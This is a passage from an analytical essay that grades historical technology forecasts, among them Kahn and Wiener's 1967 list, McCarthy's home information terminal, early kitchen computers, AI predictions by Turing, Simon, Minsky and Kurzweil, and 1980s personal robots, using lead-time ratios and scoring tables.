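### Why computers were easier to forecast

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967. Computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper for years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, had pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, a pattern now known as Moore's law. Albright argues that falling costs also sustain such trends, because cheaper parts let more people experiment, learn and contribute improvements, which lower costs again. He advises forecasters to look for technologies with sustained trends like these.

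Kahn and Wiener describe many things as "inexpensive", including houses, tunnels and missile defence, but they give prices for only two of the 100 items, a battery-operated television (less than $20) and copying (less than one cent a page). Both involve information, and Kahn and Wiener apparently felt able to be precise where they could see costs falling.

The explanation also fits housework fairly well. In 1967 a forecaster had little to measure, since Meredith Thring's table-clearing robot was a working model with no sales or falling price to extrapolate. The microwave oven was an exception. Its price had fallen by more than 60% in 12 years, and a forecaster who followed Albright's advice might have predicted that it would spread, but Kahn and Wiener did not mention it.

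Transport is hard to reconcile with Albright's explanation. It too had a long, measurable record of improvement, but extending the trend produced a wrong forecast. Kay notes that people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and could do it in six hours by jumbo jet in 1969. Thirty years later the service was much the same, except for more comfortable seats. Kahn and Wiener had expected giant supersonic jets and personal flying platforms. Kay concludes that anyone projecting past progress forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated advances in materials, transport and medicine, and that electronics was the only large area where they would have underestimated them.

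Albright could reply that aircraft never had the cheap parts and large number of experimenters that kept electronics improving. The distinction is plausible, but he drew it after the results were known. Testing its usefulness would require picking out the self-sustaining trends in several fields in advance and seeing how many lasted.

### How confident Kahn and Wiener were

Muehlhauser uses the 45% figure to argue that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that, for each of the 100 items, one could find a responsible person who thought it had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. If this means that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, they were right about half as often as they expected. Untrained people do better on general-knowledge questions, where those who say they are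 90% sure tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time.

Someone can agree with an estimate without being certain of the outcome, so Muehlhauser considers a milder reading. Kahn and Wiener may have meant that 90 to 95 of the items each had a 65% to 90% chance of happening. They would then have expected roughly 59 to 86 successes, which is still more than actually occurred.

He prefers the harsher reading because the book also has a shorter table of 25 less likely innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That range runs from odds of one to five, or a probability of about 17% (1 ÷ 6), to odds of five to one, or about 83% (5 ÷ 6). If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the shorter one, each main item must have had a probability above 83%. Even if this applied only to the 90 to 95 items they agreed with, Kahn and Wiener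 should have expected at least 75 to 79 successes.

The size of the error depends on who judges the list. Albright counted 45 successes and Hines counted 49, and with either total Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on every reading. Adding the 25 items that Hines called close would raise his total to 74, which falls within the milder range and just short of the harsher one. Hines did not accept those items, and Kahn and Wiener were probably not well calibrated, since their list looks that way only if every near miss counts as a success.

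The main defence is that Kahn and Wiener called the book "a framework for speculation" and denied that it tried to predict any particular aspect of the future. Much of it consists of what they called "surprise-free" projections, which continue current trends and leave out wars, depressions and revolutions. They warned that such a projection could be more probable than any single alternative and still have much less than one chance in a hundred of coming true. At one of the commission's meetings, Kahn said that someone who describes the future and gets it wrong bears less responsibility than someone who recommended a policy.

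Muehlhauser answers that these disclaimers apply to the book's scenarios of world politics, and that the technology list reads naturally as a set of predictions. The *Daedalus* article supports his reading, because in it Kahn and Wiener introduced the same list as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur". They were far less confident about politics, and in the same article doubted that any research group in 1900 or 1933 would have foreseen most of the major events of the following 33 years.

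Because Kahn and Wiener listed "areas" of innovation, their forecast can be read literally as predicting only that some innovation would happen in each area, as it did in housekeeping. But on this reading nearly any list of active research fields would come true, and it conflicts with their statement that every item was big enough to make a significant change by itself.

### What other experts expected

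The 45% figure is also hard to judge because, as Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 items were. It might be excellent for a list of daring predictions but poor for a list of safe ones.

The panels in RAND's 1964 study gave dates for a few similar developments. Their median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, so Kahn and Wiener took little risk in predicting better forecasting by 2000. They took more risk with home delivery of news by facsimile, which the automation panel did not expect until 2005. That panel's median date for widespread use of robots, including in households, was 1988. Kahn and Wiener's robot forecast would have looked cautious to those experts, but it still failed for household robots.

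Kahn and Wiener's forecast for computer translation held up better than RAND's because it allowed more time. RAND's experts expected automated translators in the 1970s, while Kahn and Wiener included translation among the uses of computers in item 76, with a deadline of 2000. Free translation reached the web by 1997, later than RAND's panels expected, which gives Kahn and Wiener a ratio of 30 ÷ 33 = 0.91.

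Kahn and Wiener were also more careful than the automation panel about machine intelligence. The panel's final median for a computer that could score above 150 on an IQ test was 1990. Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence on their list of less likely innovations. They did not define "true", so the item is hard to score. The ratio is 56 ÷ 33 = 1.70 if the chatbots of 2023 count, and at least 1.79 if they do not. Its failure to arrive by 2000 barely counts against them, because their odds for the items on that list went as low as one in six.

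## The home computer: John McCarthy's forecast of 1970 and what people bought

Kahn and Wiener's list included both a shared computer and a computer of one's own, and John McCarthy chose the shared one. McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped found the field of AI, was an early advocate of time-sharing, in which many people at separate keyboards use one large computer at once. In June 1970 he told a conference in Bordeaux what time-sharing could do for a household.

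*The Home Information Terminal* (McCarthy, 1972) described a typewriter keyboard and a screen, linked by telephone to a computer that held every book, magazine, newspaper, catalogue and airline timetable, as well as the subscriber's own files. McCarthy revised it in 1976, reviewed it in 1987, and reissued it in June 2000 with 28 footnotes comparing its forecasts with what had happened. He claimed "quite a few prophet points" for it, but several footnotes record failed forecasts.

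### What the terminal was for

McCarthy's forecast began with reading. A subscriber would type the name of a newspaper or book, and the first page would appear. Readers would pay for each item instead of buying a whole magazine, and publishing would cost so little that a high-school student who wrote well could compete with the *New Yorker*. "Reading advisers" would draw up lists to suit each person's interests. By 2000, McCarthy could write that the reviewers and advisers existed, but he could get a book online only if it was among some 11,000 free titles. Shops now sell most new books in electronic form, and Google has scanned millions of older ones. Many of the scanned books are still unavailable because of copyright, so the complete library he wanted does not exist.

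In 1972, McCarthy's laboratory built a news service from the Associated Press wire. According to his 1976 revision of the paper, a user could type "kissinger-moscow" to find the day's stories that mentioned Kissinger but not Moscow. People liked the service during a crisis, when the computer was also slowest. It ran until 1989 but was never released outside the laboratory.

The 1970 paper says little about mail except that subscribers could communicate with people and institutions. Six years later McCarthy was receiving about 100 messages a month over the ARPA network, which linked research computers for the US Defense Department. Sending one took ten seconds plus the typing. He noticed that colleagues often preferred messages to the telephone, and guessed this was because a message could always be sent promptly, whether or not the other person was there.

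McCarthy predicted that shoppers would see prices and stock, and could read earlier buyers' opinions of a product, such as a cure for baldness, before trying it. A program would compare sellers of sports cars and might negotiate with the sellers' own programs. Travellers would book flights and hotels without waiting on the telephone. In 2000 McCarthy wrote beside the passage, "All this has happened." That was fair for reservations and customer reviews, but hardly any shoppers were using programs that negotiate.

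He also expected people to buy programs through the terminal. Anyone could write one, store it and announce it, and the system would collect the price. Phone app stores, which date from 2008, work much like this, except that the store's owner takes a commission and decides what to admit. McCarthy had worried about monopolies of that sort, and wanted the programs and the computers to have different owners.

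McCarthy was less accurate about two larger hopes. He thought factories would make single objects to a customer's design for little more than the cost of mass production, but in 2000 he noted that this had not happened. He also thought that readers who could instantly call up a reply to any controversial article would converge on considered positions. In a footnote to this second prediction, he wrote that there had been proposals.

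### His prices and his dates

McCarthy gave no year for any of these uses in the 1970 paper, but he did forecast the price of the equipment. A screen and keyboard that worked over a telephone line then cost about $10,000. He expected the price to fall to between $500 and $1,000 by 1975, because businesses and laboratories would create the market before households did. In 1976 the price was still about $3,000, and he moved the same forecast to 1980. He also kept a sentence saying that the hardware would be too expensive for widespread home use for "probably another five years", which moved the implied date from 1975 to 1981.

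In 1977 the electronics chain Radio Shack began selling a complete computer with a screen for about $600. It showed only 16 lines of text and needed extra equipment to use the telephone, so McCarthy's first date was too early and his second was roughly right. He was too pessimistic, however, about magnetic disks. In 1970 keeping one book on a disk would have cost $5 to $10 a month, and he hoped instead to use a new laser device that held a trillion bits for $1 million, or about $4 a book. Disks then improved so much that by 2000 a book cost less to keep on a disk than on a shelf.

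McCarthy gave his clearest date for the whole development in *Home Computer Terminals*, a note of January 1976. He wrote that the terminal would change how people conduct their personal business as much as the car had changed how they get around, and that this would begin within five years and happen within 20. A change on that scale has to reach ordinary homes, so the test is again whether half of American households, or half of adults, had taken it up.

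The Census Bureau found that 8% of households had a computer in 1984, 23% in 1993, 37% in 1997 and 51% in August 2000. Home internet access rose from 18% in 1997 to 50% in September 2001. According to Pew Research Center surveys, 22% of adults had bought something online in 2000 and about half had by 2007, and 51% used online banking in 2013.

| Forecast | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
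|---|---|---|---|
| 1970: home terminal for $500–1,000 by 1975 | Computer with screen for about $600 in 1977 | Late (at least 1.4) | Different |
| 1976: change begins by 1981 | Companies sold computer time to home users from 1979 | Early (0.6) | As forecast |
| 1976: screen and keyboard common by 1996 | Computers in half of homes by 2000 | On time (1.2) | Different |
| 1976: nationwide information at home by 1996 | Internet in half of homes by 2001 | On time (1.25) | As forecast |
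| 1976: shopping from home by 1996 | Half of adults had bought online by 2007 | Late (1.55) | As forecast |
| 1976: paying bills from home by 1996 | Half of adults banked online by 2013 | Late (1.85) | As forecast |

Internet access received the highest score that still counts as on time. In 1996, when the forecast was due, only about a third of homes had a computer, so anyone who checked then would have called the forecast a failure. The equipment spread first, and people took several more years to trust it with their money.

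Video calls took longer still. McCarthy did not forecast them, and mentioned the Picturephone, AT&T's experimental video service, only because its lines might carry text faster. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of the video telephone counts as "on time" because free calls over the internet existed by 2006. But Pew found that only 19% of adults had tried a video call by 2010, while 81% made one during the first year or so of the Covid pandemic. If Kahn and Wiener meant that most people would use video telephones, their ratio is at least 43 ÷ 33 = 1.3, which is late.

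### The error McCarthy called his biggest

In *Home Terminals Revisited* (1987), McCarthy wrote that he had been right about computers in the home and about their main uses, communication and information. His "biggest error" was not foreseeing that people would buy computers instead of subscribing to services through a terminal.

McCarthy did not think the buyers had made the better choice. A home computer with disks, a printer and enough memory cost much more than a terminal, and most of its power sat idle. Its owner also had to make backups and find software. McCarthy and his wife each had a terminal at home, on a leased line to Stanford's computer, and he was sure that this was cheaper. He gave a commercial explanation for why people bought computers anyway. Someone who buys a computer takes the risk of not using it much, whereas a service that charges by use bears that risk itself. Having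 paid, the owner has a reason to learn how to use the machine, and if it disappoints, advertisers suggest a better one. He added that people enjoy owning technology as they enjoy owning art.

Prices suggest a simpler reason, at least for heavy users. In 1970 *Life* magazine profiled the Rodmans, a Pennsylvania family who already had what McCarthy was describing. They used a Teletype, a typewriter-like terminal connected by telephone to a shared computer, for mortgage sums, homework and games. Afflictor's *Compact Consumer Computers Have Quietly Entered The Household* reprints the opening of the article, which gives the cost as $110 a month plus $7.50 an hour. An hour a day would have come to about $335 a month, so two years of use would have cost about $8,000, the price the magazine quoted for a small computer. Seven years later a basic machine cost less than two months of the Rodmans' service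 at that rate. Shared services got cheaper too, but their customers still had to keep track of their hours, unlike people who owned a computer.

France came closer to McCarthy's plan. He had joked in 1970 that readers might want the government to give television fans a free terminal. In the 1980s the French state telephone company gave millions of households the Minitel, a small screen and keyboard for looking up phone numbers, booking trains and shopping. In 2000 McCarthy cited it as an example of the limited service he had warned against, one that could not grow to do everything else. France closed it in 2012.

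The error also looks smaller now than it did in 1987. People own their devices, but their mail, photographs, films and often their documents are stored on remote computers that they rent by subscription or use for free. McCarthy had noticed the beginnings of this, remarking that many home computers served mainly as terminals.

### Two computers for the kitchen

While McCarthy was thinking about libraries, other people were trying to computerise housework. James Sutherland, an engineer at the electrical company Westinghouse, built the ECHO IV (Electronic Computing Home Operator) as a private project in his Pittsburgh basement. He used circuit boards from a control computer that a power station had returned as unreliable. The ECHO IV started work in April 1966. It filled four cabinets and, according to the Computer History Museum, weighed about 800 pounds. It drew two kilowatts, so Sutherland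 knocked a hole in the basement wall for a fan.

His notes for a conference of home economists in Dallas in June 1967 list twelve household tasks for the machine, including recipes, menus, food stocks, shopping lists and the monthly budget. The Computer History Museum's *ECHO-IV Home Computer Publicity* (2024) includes the notes and the talk given by his wife Ruth, a home economics graduate. She told the audience that the computer was not yet doing as many household jobs as the family had hoped. She said it had printed some address labels and would soon take over the bookkeeping. She also thought homemakers would rank a computer last among appliances.

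Magazines made the machine sound more impressive than Sutherland remembers, and later accounts describe it completing the family finances automatically. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of James Sutherland* (2023), he recalls that it ran the clocks, changed television channels, turned the aerial, controlled the hi-fi and played "Silent Night" on odd hours. Much of what it did well was word processing. Ruth used it to print fresh copies of recipes when the old ones got dirty, and the family wrote Christmas letters on it.

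The Honeywell Kitchen Computer appeared on the cover of the department store Neiman-Marcus's 1969 Christmas catalogue. It cost $10,600 and came with a built-in cutting board, an apron, a cookbook and a two-week programming course. The Computer History Museum's *Bytes for Bites* points out that the cook would have had to enter everything in binary with switches and read the results in binary from lights. Nobody is known to have bought one. *The curious case of the kitchen computer* (Atkinson, 2010) shows that it was a publicity stunt in a catalogue known for fantasy gifts, though it is often cited as an example of a failed product. The machine inside was a real Honeywell minicomputer, the successor to the model that ran the first node of the ARPA network.

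Home computers were poorly suited to recipes and accounts because people had to type everything in. A card already holds a recipe, and a computer adds little until someone has copied the recipe into it. McCarthy made the same point in 1980 about programs to track the contents of the pantry. He wrote that people would find it too much trouble to record every item, and that even with a bar-code reader, geneticists might have to breed hens that laid bar-coded eggs.

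The same uses succeeded once households no longer had to enter the information themselves. AllRecipes.com opened in 1997 with recipes that anyone could search, and banks already recorded every payment, so online customers could see their accounts without typing them in. In *Kitchen Bytes*, a 2023 history of kitchen computers, Ketchum concludes that a smartphone with an internet connection fulfils most of what the machines' early developers promised, but she notes that in most cases a person still makes the dinner.

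### Mauchly's pocket computer

John Mauchly, co-inventor of the early electronic computer ENIAC, had told a meeting of industrial engineers in 1962 that everyone would have a computer in "a decade or so". According to the Associated Press story reprinted in The 60s at 50's *November 1962* (2012), he had already built one the size of a suitcase and was working on a pocket version, which would send the housewife's shopping list to the store so that she only had to collect the bundles. He reasoned that the effort to shrink the components of missiles and spacecraft would make small computers cheap, and Realtime 1960s quotes him as seeing no reason why "the average boy or girl" could not master one.

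Pew's surveys put smartphone ownership at 35% of adults in 2011 and 56% in 2013, so half had one by about 2012. Mauchly's ratio is therefore 50 ÷ 10 = 5, which is very late, but he was right that each person would own and carry a computer. McCarthy gave a much better date but did not foresee either the owning or the carrying. He did expect a "book-size portable terminal" for reading in bed, but he saw the telephone as the line that connected it. By 2023, about 15% of American adults had a smartphone and no home broadband.

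### Why McCarthy did better than most

McCarthy based his forecast on falling prices he could observe, the kind of trend that Albright recommends. He was also describing something he already used, whereas Thring had never lived with a robot maid. McCarthy's laboratory had run a time-sharing system since 1965, and by 1976 he had watched temporary secretaries learn to edit documents on it with a little help from their colleagues.

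The service could also start small, since McCarthy pointed out that it would pay with only a small minority of households, and he expected well-off enthusiasts to cover the early costs. Almost everything he promised was information, and a family could try the service without the alterations to the house that Frances Gabe's washable rooms required.

McCarthy's largest mistake about money was to expect readers to pay a small sum for each article. He also thought that advertisers would no longer be able to force advertisements on people, because a program could easily screen them out. In 2000 he conceded that this "hasn't really happened yet". Programs that block advertisements do exist, but most readers preferred free pages with advertisements to a bill for each article. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported about $265 billion in advertising revenue for 2024.

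## The talking assistant and the dates AI researchers gave it

Users of McCarthy's news service had to type commands, but other researchers expected machines that people could talk to, and several gave dates. Later writers often repeat these forecasts with the wrong year or out of context, so the original wording is worth checking.

### Turing's five-minute conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that "in about fifty years' time" computers would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The machine would therefore have to mislead only about three questioners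 in ten, compared with five in ten if they guessed at random.

In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, though critics objected that the pose excused its mistakes. A 2025 study at the University of California, San Diego, gave a firmer result. Questioners spent five minutes typing to a person and a program at once, and they took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young adult. In 1950 Turing had forecast that this would take about 50 years. It took 64 years if the 2014 result counts and 75 if only the 2025 one does, which is 1.28 or 1.5 times as long as he forecast.

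He also said the computer would need about a billion binary digits of memory, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary home computers had that much by about 2000, but it was far too little. GPT-3, a 2020 predecessor of ChatGPT, consists of 175 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 2,800 times as much space at two bytes each.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast gets no ratio because nobody has measured public opinion on this, though people still dispute in 2026 whether machines think. He presented both forecasts as conjectures, which he thought harmless if clearly labelled.

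### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Popular accounts usually date the prediction to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, traces it to a 1960 paper on whether machines would manage corporations. The earlier date moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980.

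In the surrounding passage, Simon used the economists' principle of comparative advantage to work out which jobs people and machines would do. Under this principle, work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. A manager who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more elsewhere. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough, irregular surroundings, along with some problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting a machine with general human intelligence.

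Simon's prediction that people would still have jobs softens his forecast about machines less than it might seem. He could consistently predict both, because comparative advantage would leave people with some work even if machines could do all of it better. He was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980. His ideas about the division of labour have lasted better, and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that they held up remarkably well.

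### The prediction that Minsky denied

The most extravagant forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) wrote that Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would tell jokes, play office politics, read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky's colleagues reportedly thought 15 years more likely.

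Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach described following Shakey down a corridor, but Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said his team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article also misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Some of its details are evidence against its headline forecast. Darrach reports that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English and that computers had trouble telling speech from noise. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, said it took a page of instructions to explain to a computer that Mary had not eaten her little lamb.

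The *Life* forecast is not graded here because Minsky may not have made it. But in 1967 he wrote under his own name that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 30 years, the deadline was 1997. He was writing about intellect, so the systems of 2026 may well count as a solution, even though they cannot grease a car, one of the tasks in the *Life* forecast.

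Minsky later said he had really agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky saying so before 1981. McCarthy was using a similar range by 1977, and in 1978 he reportedly put domestic robots "anywhere from five to 500 years away", a range so wide that the forecast could hardly be wrong.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, stated his uncertainty more usefully. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he expected a machine capable of designing better machines by 1978, but in 1970 he postponed the date by 16 years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

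By then the best-known forecasters were more optimistic than most of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42%, the largest group, thought they would take more than 50, putting them after 2022. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1961 that translating languages and recognising patterns might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. He gave no date. The neural networks behind today's assistants work much like this, though they run as software on ordinary digital chips.

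### Apple's film and the assistants that followed

In 1987 Apple made *Knowledge Navigator*, a short film about a professor with a folding tablet. The tablet's assistant, a man in a bow tie who appears on the screen, reads out the professor's messages and appointments, finds research on deforestation and calls a colleague. The film doesn't give a year, but the professor asks for an article about five years old and the assistant finds one from 2006, so the story takes place in about 2011.

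Apple launched Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. Siri began as a spin-off from the institute that built Shakey. It could keep a diary and place a call, but it understood a limited range of requests and could not have discussed deforestation. In 2014 Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker that answers questions and switches on the lights, much like the intercom that the Associated Press predicted in 1950. Amazon counted 600 million devices with its Alexa assistant in February 2025. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could converse on almost any subject. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

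Conversing, answering reliably and acting for the user are separate abilities that arrived at different times. ChatGPT conversed fluently from the start, but in 2023 a New York judge fined lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases it had invented. The assistants of late 2026 can look things up before answering, yet they still sometimes make up answers. Siri could run small errands in 2011. Larger ones became possible later, with software that operates websites. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's Operator could fill a grocery basket and then hand control to the user for payment.

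The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had developed reading machines and speech-recognition software, expected assistants to handle larger errands much sooner. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he forecast that people would make most routine purchases and reservations through a "virtual personality" by 2009, and that reliable household robots would be everywhere by 2019.

| Forecast | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
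|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: passes for human in a five-minute conversation by about 2000 | A program did so in a 2025 trial | Late (1.5) | As forecast |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work by 1980 | Much manual work is still beyond them | Not yet (at least 3.3) | None |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" by about 1997 | Systems of 2026 do a wide range of intellectual work | Late at best (at least 1.97) | As forecast, at best |
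| Apple, 1987: assistant that converses in 2011 | ChatGPT released in 2022 | Late (1.46) | As forecast |
| Apple, 1987: assistant whose answers need no checking in 2011 | Assistants still invent some answers | Not yet (at least 1.63) | None |
| Apple, 1987: assistant that keeps a diary and places calls in 2011 | Siri launched in 2011 | On time (1.0) | As forecast |
| Kurzweil, 1999: most routine purchases through a virtual personality by 2009 | Most shoppers still place their own orders | Not yet (at least 2.7) | None |
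| Kurzweil, 1999: reliable household robots everywhere by 2019 | About one American adult in seven has a robot vacuum cleaner | Not yet (at least 1.35) | None |

### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Kurzweil is unusual among forecasters in having published a score for his own predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 forecasts for 2009 in the 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86%. He had earlier credited himself with 102 of 108 forecasts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

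In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, tested the claim with outside judges. He split the forecasts into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Nine of them made 531 assessments, each working through the statements in a different random order. They used a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to mark and made 204 assessments.

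| Judge | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86%, including "essentially correct" | 2%, plus 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% false or weakly false |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% true or weakly true | 57% false or weakly false |

Leniency about dates explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score and Armstrong's. Kurzweil called forecasts "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two, and without them his score is still 78%. Armstrong also allowed two extra years, to 2011, which is almost exactly this report's "on time" limit for a ten-year forecast.

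The different totals cannot explain the gap between the scores either. Even if all 127 predictions that Kurzweil counted as successes were correct and all 25 extra statements in Armstrong's list were false, the score would be 127 out of 172, or 74%.

Most of the gap must therefore come from how the judges interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also written that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, partly because he counted each processor on a multi-processor chip as a computer. On translating telephones, he pointed out that he had said "commonly used", not ubiquitous, and that phone translation apps were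 popular within months of going on sale in 2009.

Armstrong told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt. They were to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood a forecast to mean, and whether that reader could have made a profit by believing it. A jeweller who believed the forecast about jewelry would have gained very little. The instructions were more generous to trivial predictions, which counted in full.

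The volunteers may have missed products that Kurzweil knew about, and he complained that critics were sometimes ignorant of the current situation. The 12-point difference between the two groups shows how much the score depends on the judge, although the Youtopia volunteers did not mark a random selection of predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu gave him 7%, but Luu used a list on Wikipedia, so the figure is not directly comparable. Kurzweil's own figure is still hard to defend, because none of these outside judges scored him above 50%.

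Kurzweil has a better argument about lateness. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil says that if one passed in 2033, he would lose the money but his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics expected it to take centuries. The lead-time ratio supports him, since 31 years instead of the predicted 27 is a ratio of 1.15, which counts as on time.

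In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts, using much the same scale and telling volunteers to rely on their intuitive reading where the wording was ambiguous. This time 34 people made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. They rated about a quarter true or weakly true and about half plainly false, so these forecasts, with twice the lead time, did considerably worse than the earlier set. The five statements unanimously rated false all concerned virtual reality.

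### Conversation before housework

When ChatGPT appeared, 42 years after Simon's deadline, no machine on sale could tidy an ordinary room. Few forecasters had expected such a gap between conversation and housework. RAND's automation panel had predicted that household robots and a machine that could pass IQ tests would arrive only two years apart. The forecast attributed to Minsky described a single machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car.

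Kurzweil expected the assistant ten years before the robot, though he was too early with both. Simon came close to the right order for a different reason. In his 1960 paper, which Langlois quotes at length, he listed where people still had the greatest advantage over machines: flexible problem-solving, the use of the senses and hands, and legs that could carry these abilities over rough ground. Machines have since improved most at flexible problem-solving, probably because they could learn it from existing human writing. Clearing toys off a bedroom floor also requires the other two.

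## The personal robots of the 1980s and the household robots of 2026

In the early 1980s, several American companies began selling "personal robots", a name that borrowed some of the personal computer's appeal. Home computers had just moved beyond hobbyists and into ordinary shops, and the makers hoped robots would follow. Factories, especially in Japan, were also installing more robots every year, which according to Smithsonian Magazine led people to believe that household robots would arrive soon. Restaurants in southern California and Tokyo tried out robot waiters.

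### HERO, Topo and Engelberger's helper

Heathkit, which sold electronics kits, released the HERO 1 in 1982. It cost about $1,500 as a kit and $2,500 ready-built (roughly $8,500 in today's money). The robot rolled on three wheels, measured distances with ultrasound, and detected light, sound and movement. Buyers could add a voice and an arm that lifted about a pound. Its computer had 4 kilobytes of memory, and owners programmed its movements one at a time. It could repeat a routine but could not tell household objects apart. By most accounts Heathkit sold about 14,000, mainly to schools and hobbyists who wanted to learn robotics. Those sales were respectable for a teaching kit, but hardly anyone could have used the robot for housework.

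Nolan Bushnell, founder of the video-game company Atari, aimed more directly at the home. His company Androbot sold Topo, a waist-high plastic robot that followed commands from a home computer but could not pick anything up. Reported prices run from about $500 to $1,600, depending on the version. A more ambitious model, BOB (short for "Brains On Board"), was meant to carry its own computers and find its way around people and furniture. Androbot also planned a special refrigerator from which BOB could collect a beer. The company dropped a planned stock offering in 1983, never put BOB into production, and had collapsed by the mid-1980s.

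Joseph Engelberger, who had built the business that put the first industrial robot to work at General Motors in 1961, knew more about selling robots than either company. In 1984 he founded a new company to make service robots, and he spent much of the rest of his career arguing for a household helper that would fetch, cook and clean for old people so they could stay in their own homes. He never found the money to build it, but his company produced HelpMate, a wheeled cabinet that carried meals, records and medicines along hospital corridors from the late 1980s. HelpMate had no arms, so staff loaded and unloaded it.

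The personal robots of the 1980s would have failed even at low prices, because none of them did a chore. Engelberger succeeded with the part of the job that required only moving from place to place, and the makers of robot vacuum cleaners later did the same.

### The dated forecasts

The most detailed forecast of the period came a few years before the boom. At a Caltech workshop in March 1975, Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who directed a large computing laboratory at MIT, described a household robot that he thought someone could make "almost immediately". Caltech's magazine printed his talk in *Speaking . . . Robotics* (1975). A housewife would attach a handle to the robot and vacuum a room with it, and it would later try to repeat what she had done, consulting "a big computer downtown" when necessary. It would patrol the house at night, and if it met a burglar it would "crouch in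 a dark corner and bark ferociously".

Fredkin thought a manufacturer could produce the robot for $25,000 each, about $150,000 in today's money, if it planned to make about 250,000 of them. He estimated that the owners of a million big houses would pay that, because a domestic servant cost more. The price might eventually fall to $10,000, when families would choose between a robot and a second car. He guessed that sales would exceed a trillion dollars over 30 years.

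In the winter of 1985–86, Bernie Woller wrote in *Management Quarterly* that in ten years personal robots would be able to wash windows, make beds and vacuum floors. Carroll's *The Promise of Technology* quotes this among other over-optimistic forecasts. In April 1988 the *Los Angeles Times Magazine* published "L.A. 2013", which followed a fictional family, the Morrows, through a day 25 years in the future. Their house turned itself on in the morning, and they had a mobile robot for household chores.

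Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that the perception and movement of a one-year-old were very hard to reproduce. He still forecast, in *Scientific American* in December 1999, that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with minds comparable to a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He expected robots with the abilities of a mouse, a monkey and a human being to follow at intervals of about ten years.

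The table scores each forecast on whether what it predicted exists. "At best" means that the score depends on whether the robots companies now offer count, which is discussed below.

| Forecast | What happened | Timing mark | Form mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin, 1975: floor-cleaning robot "almost immediately" | Robot vacuum cleaners on sale from 2001 | Late (5.2, taking the phrase as five years) | As forecast |
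| Fredkin, 1975: over a trillion dollars of household robots by 2005 | Sales far smaller | Not yet (at least 1.7) | None |
| Woller, 1985: personal robots vacuum by 1995 | Robot vacuum cleaners on sale from 2001 | Late (1.6) | Different |
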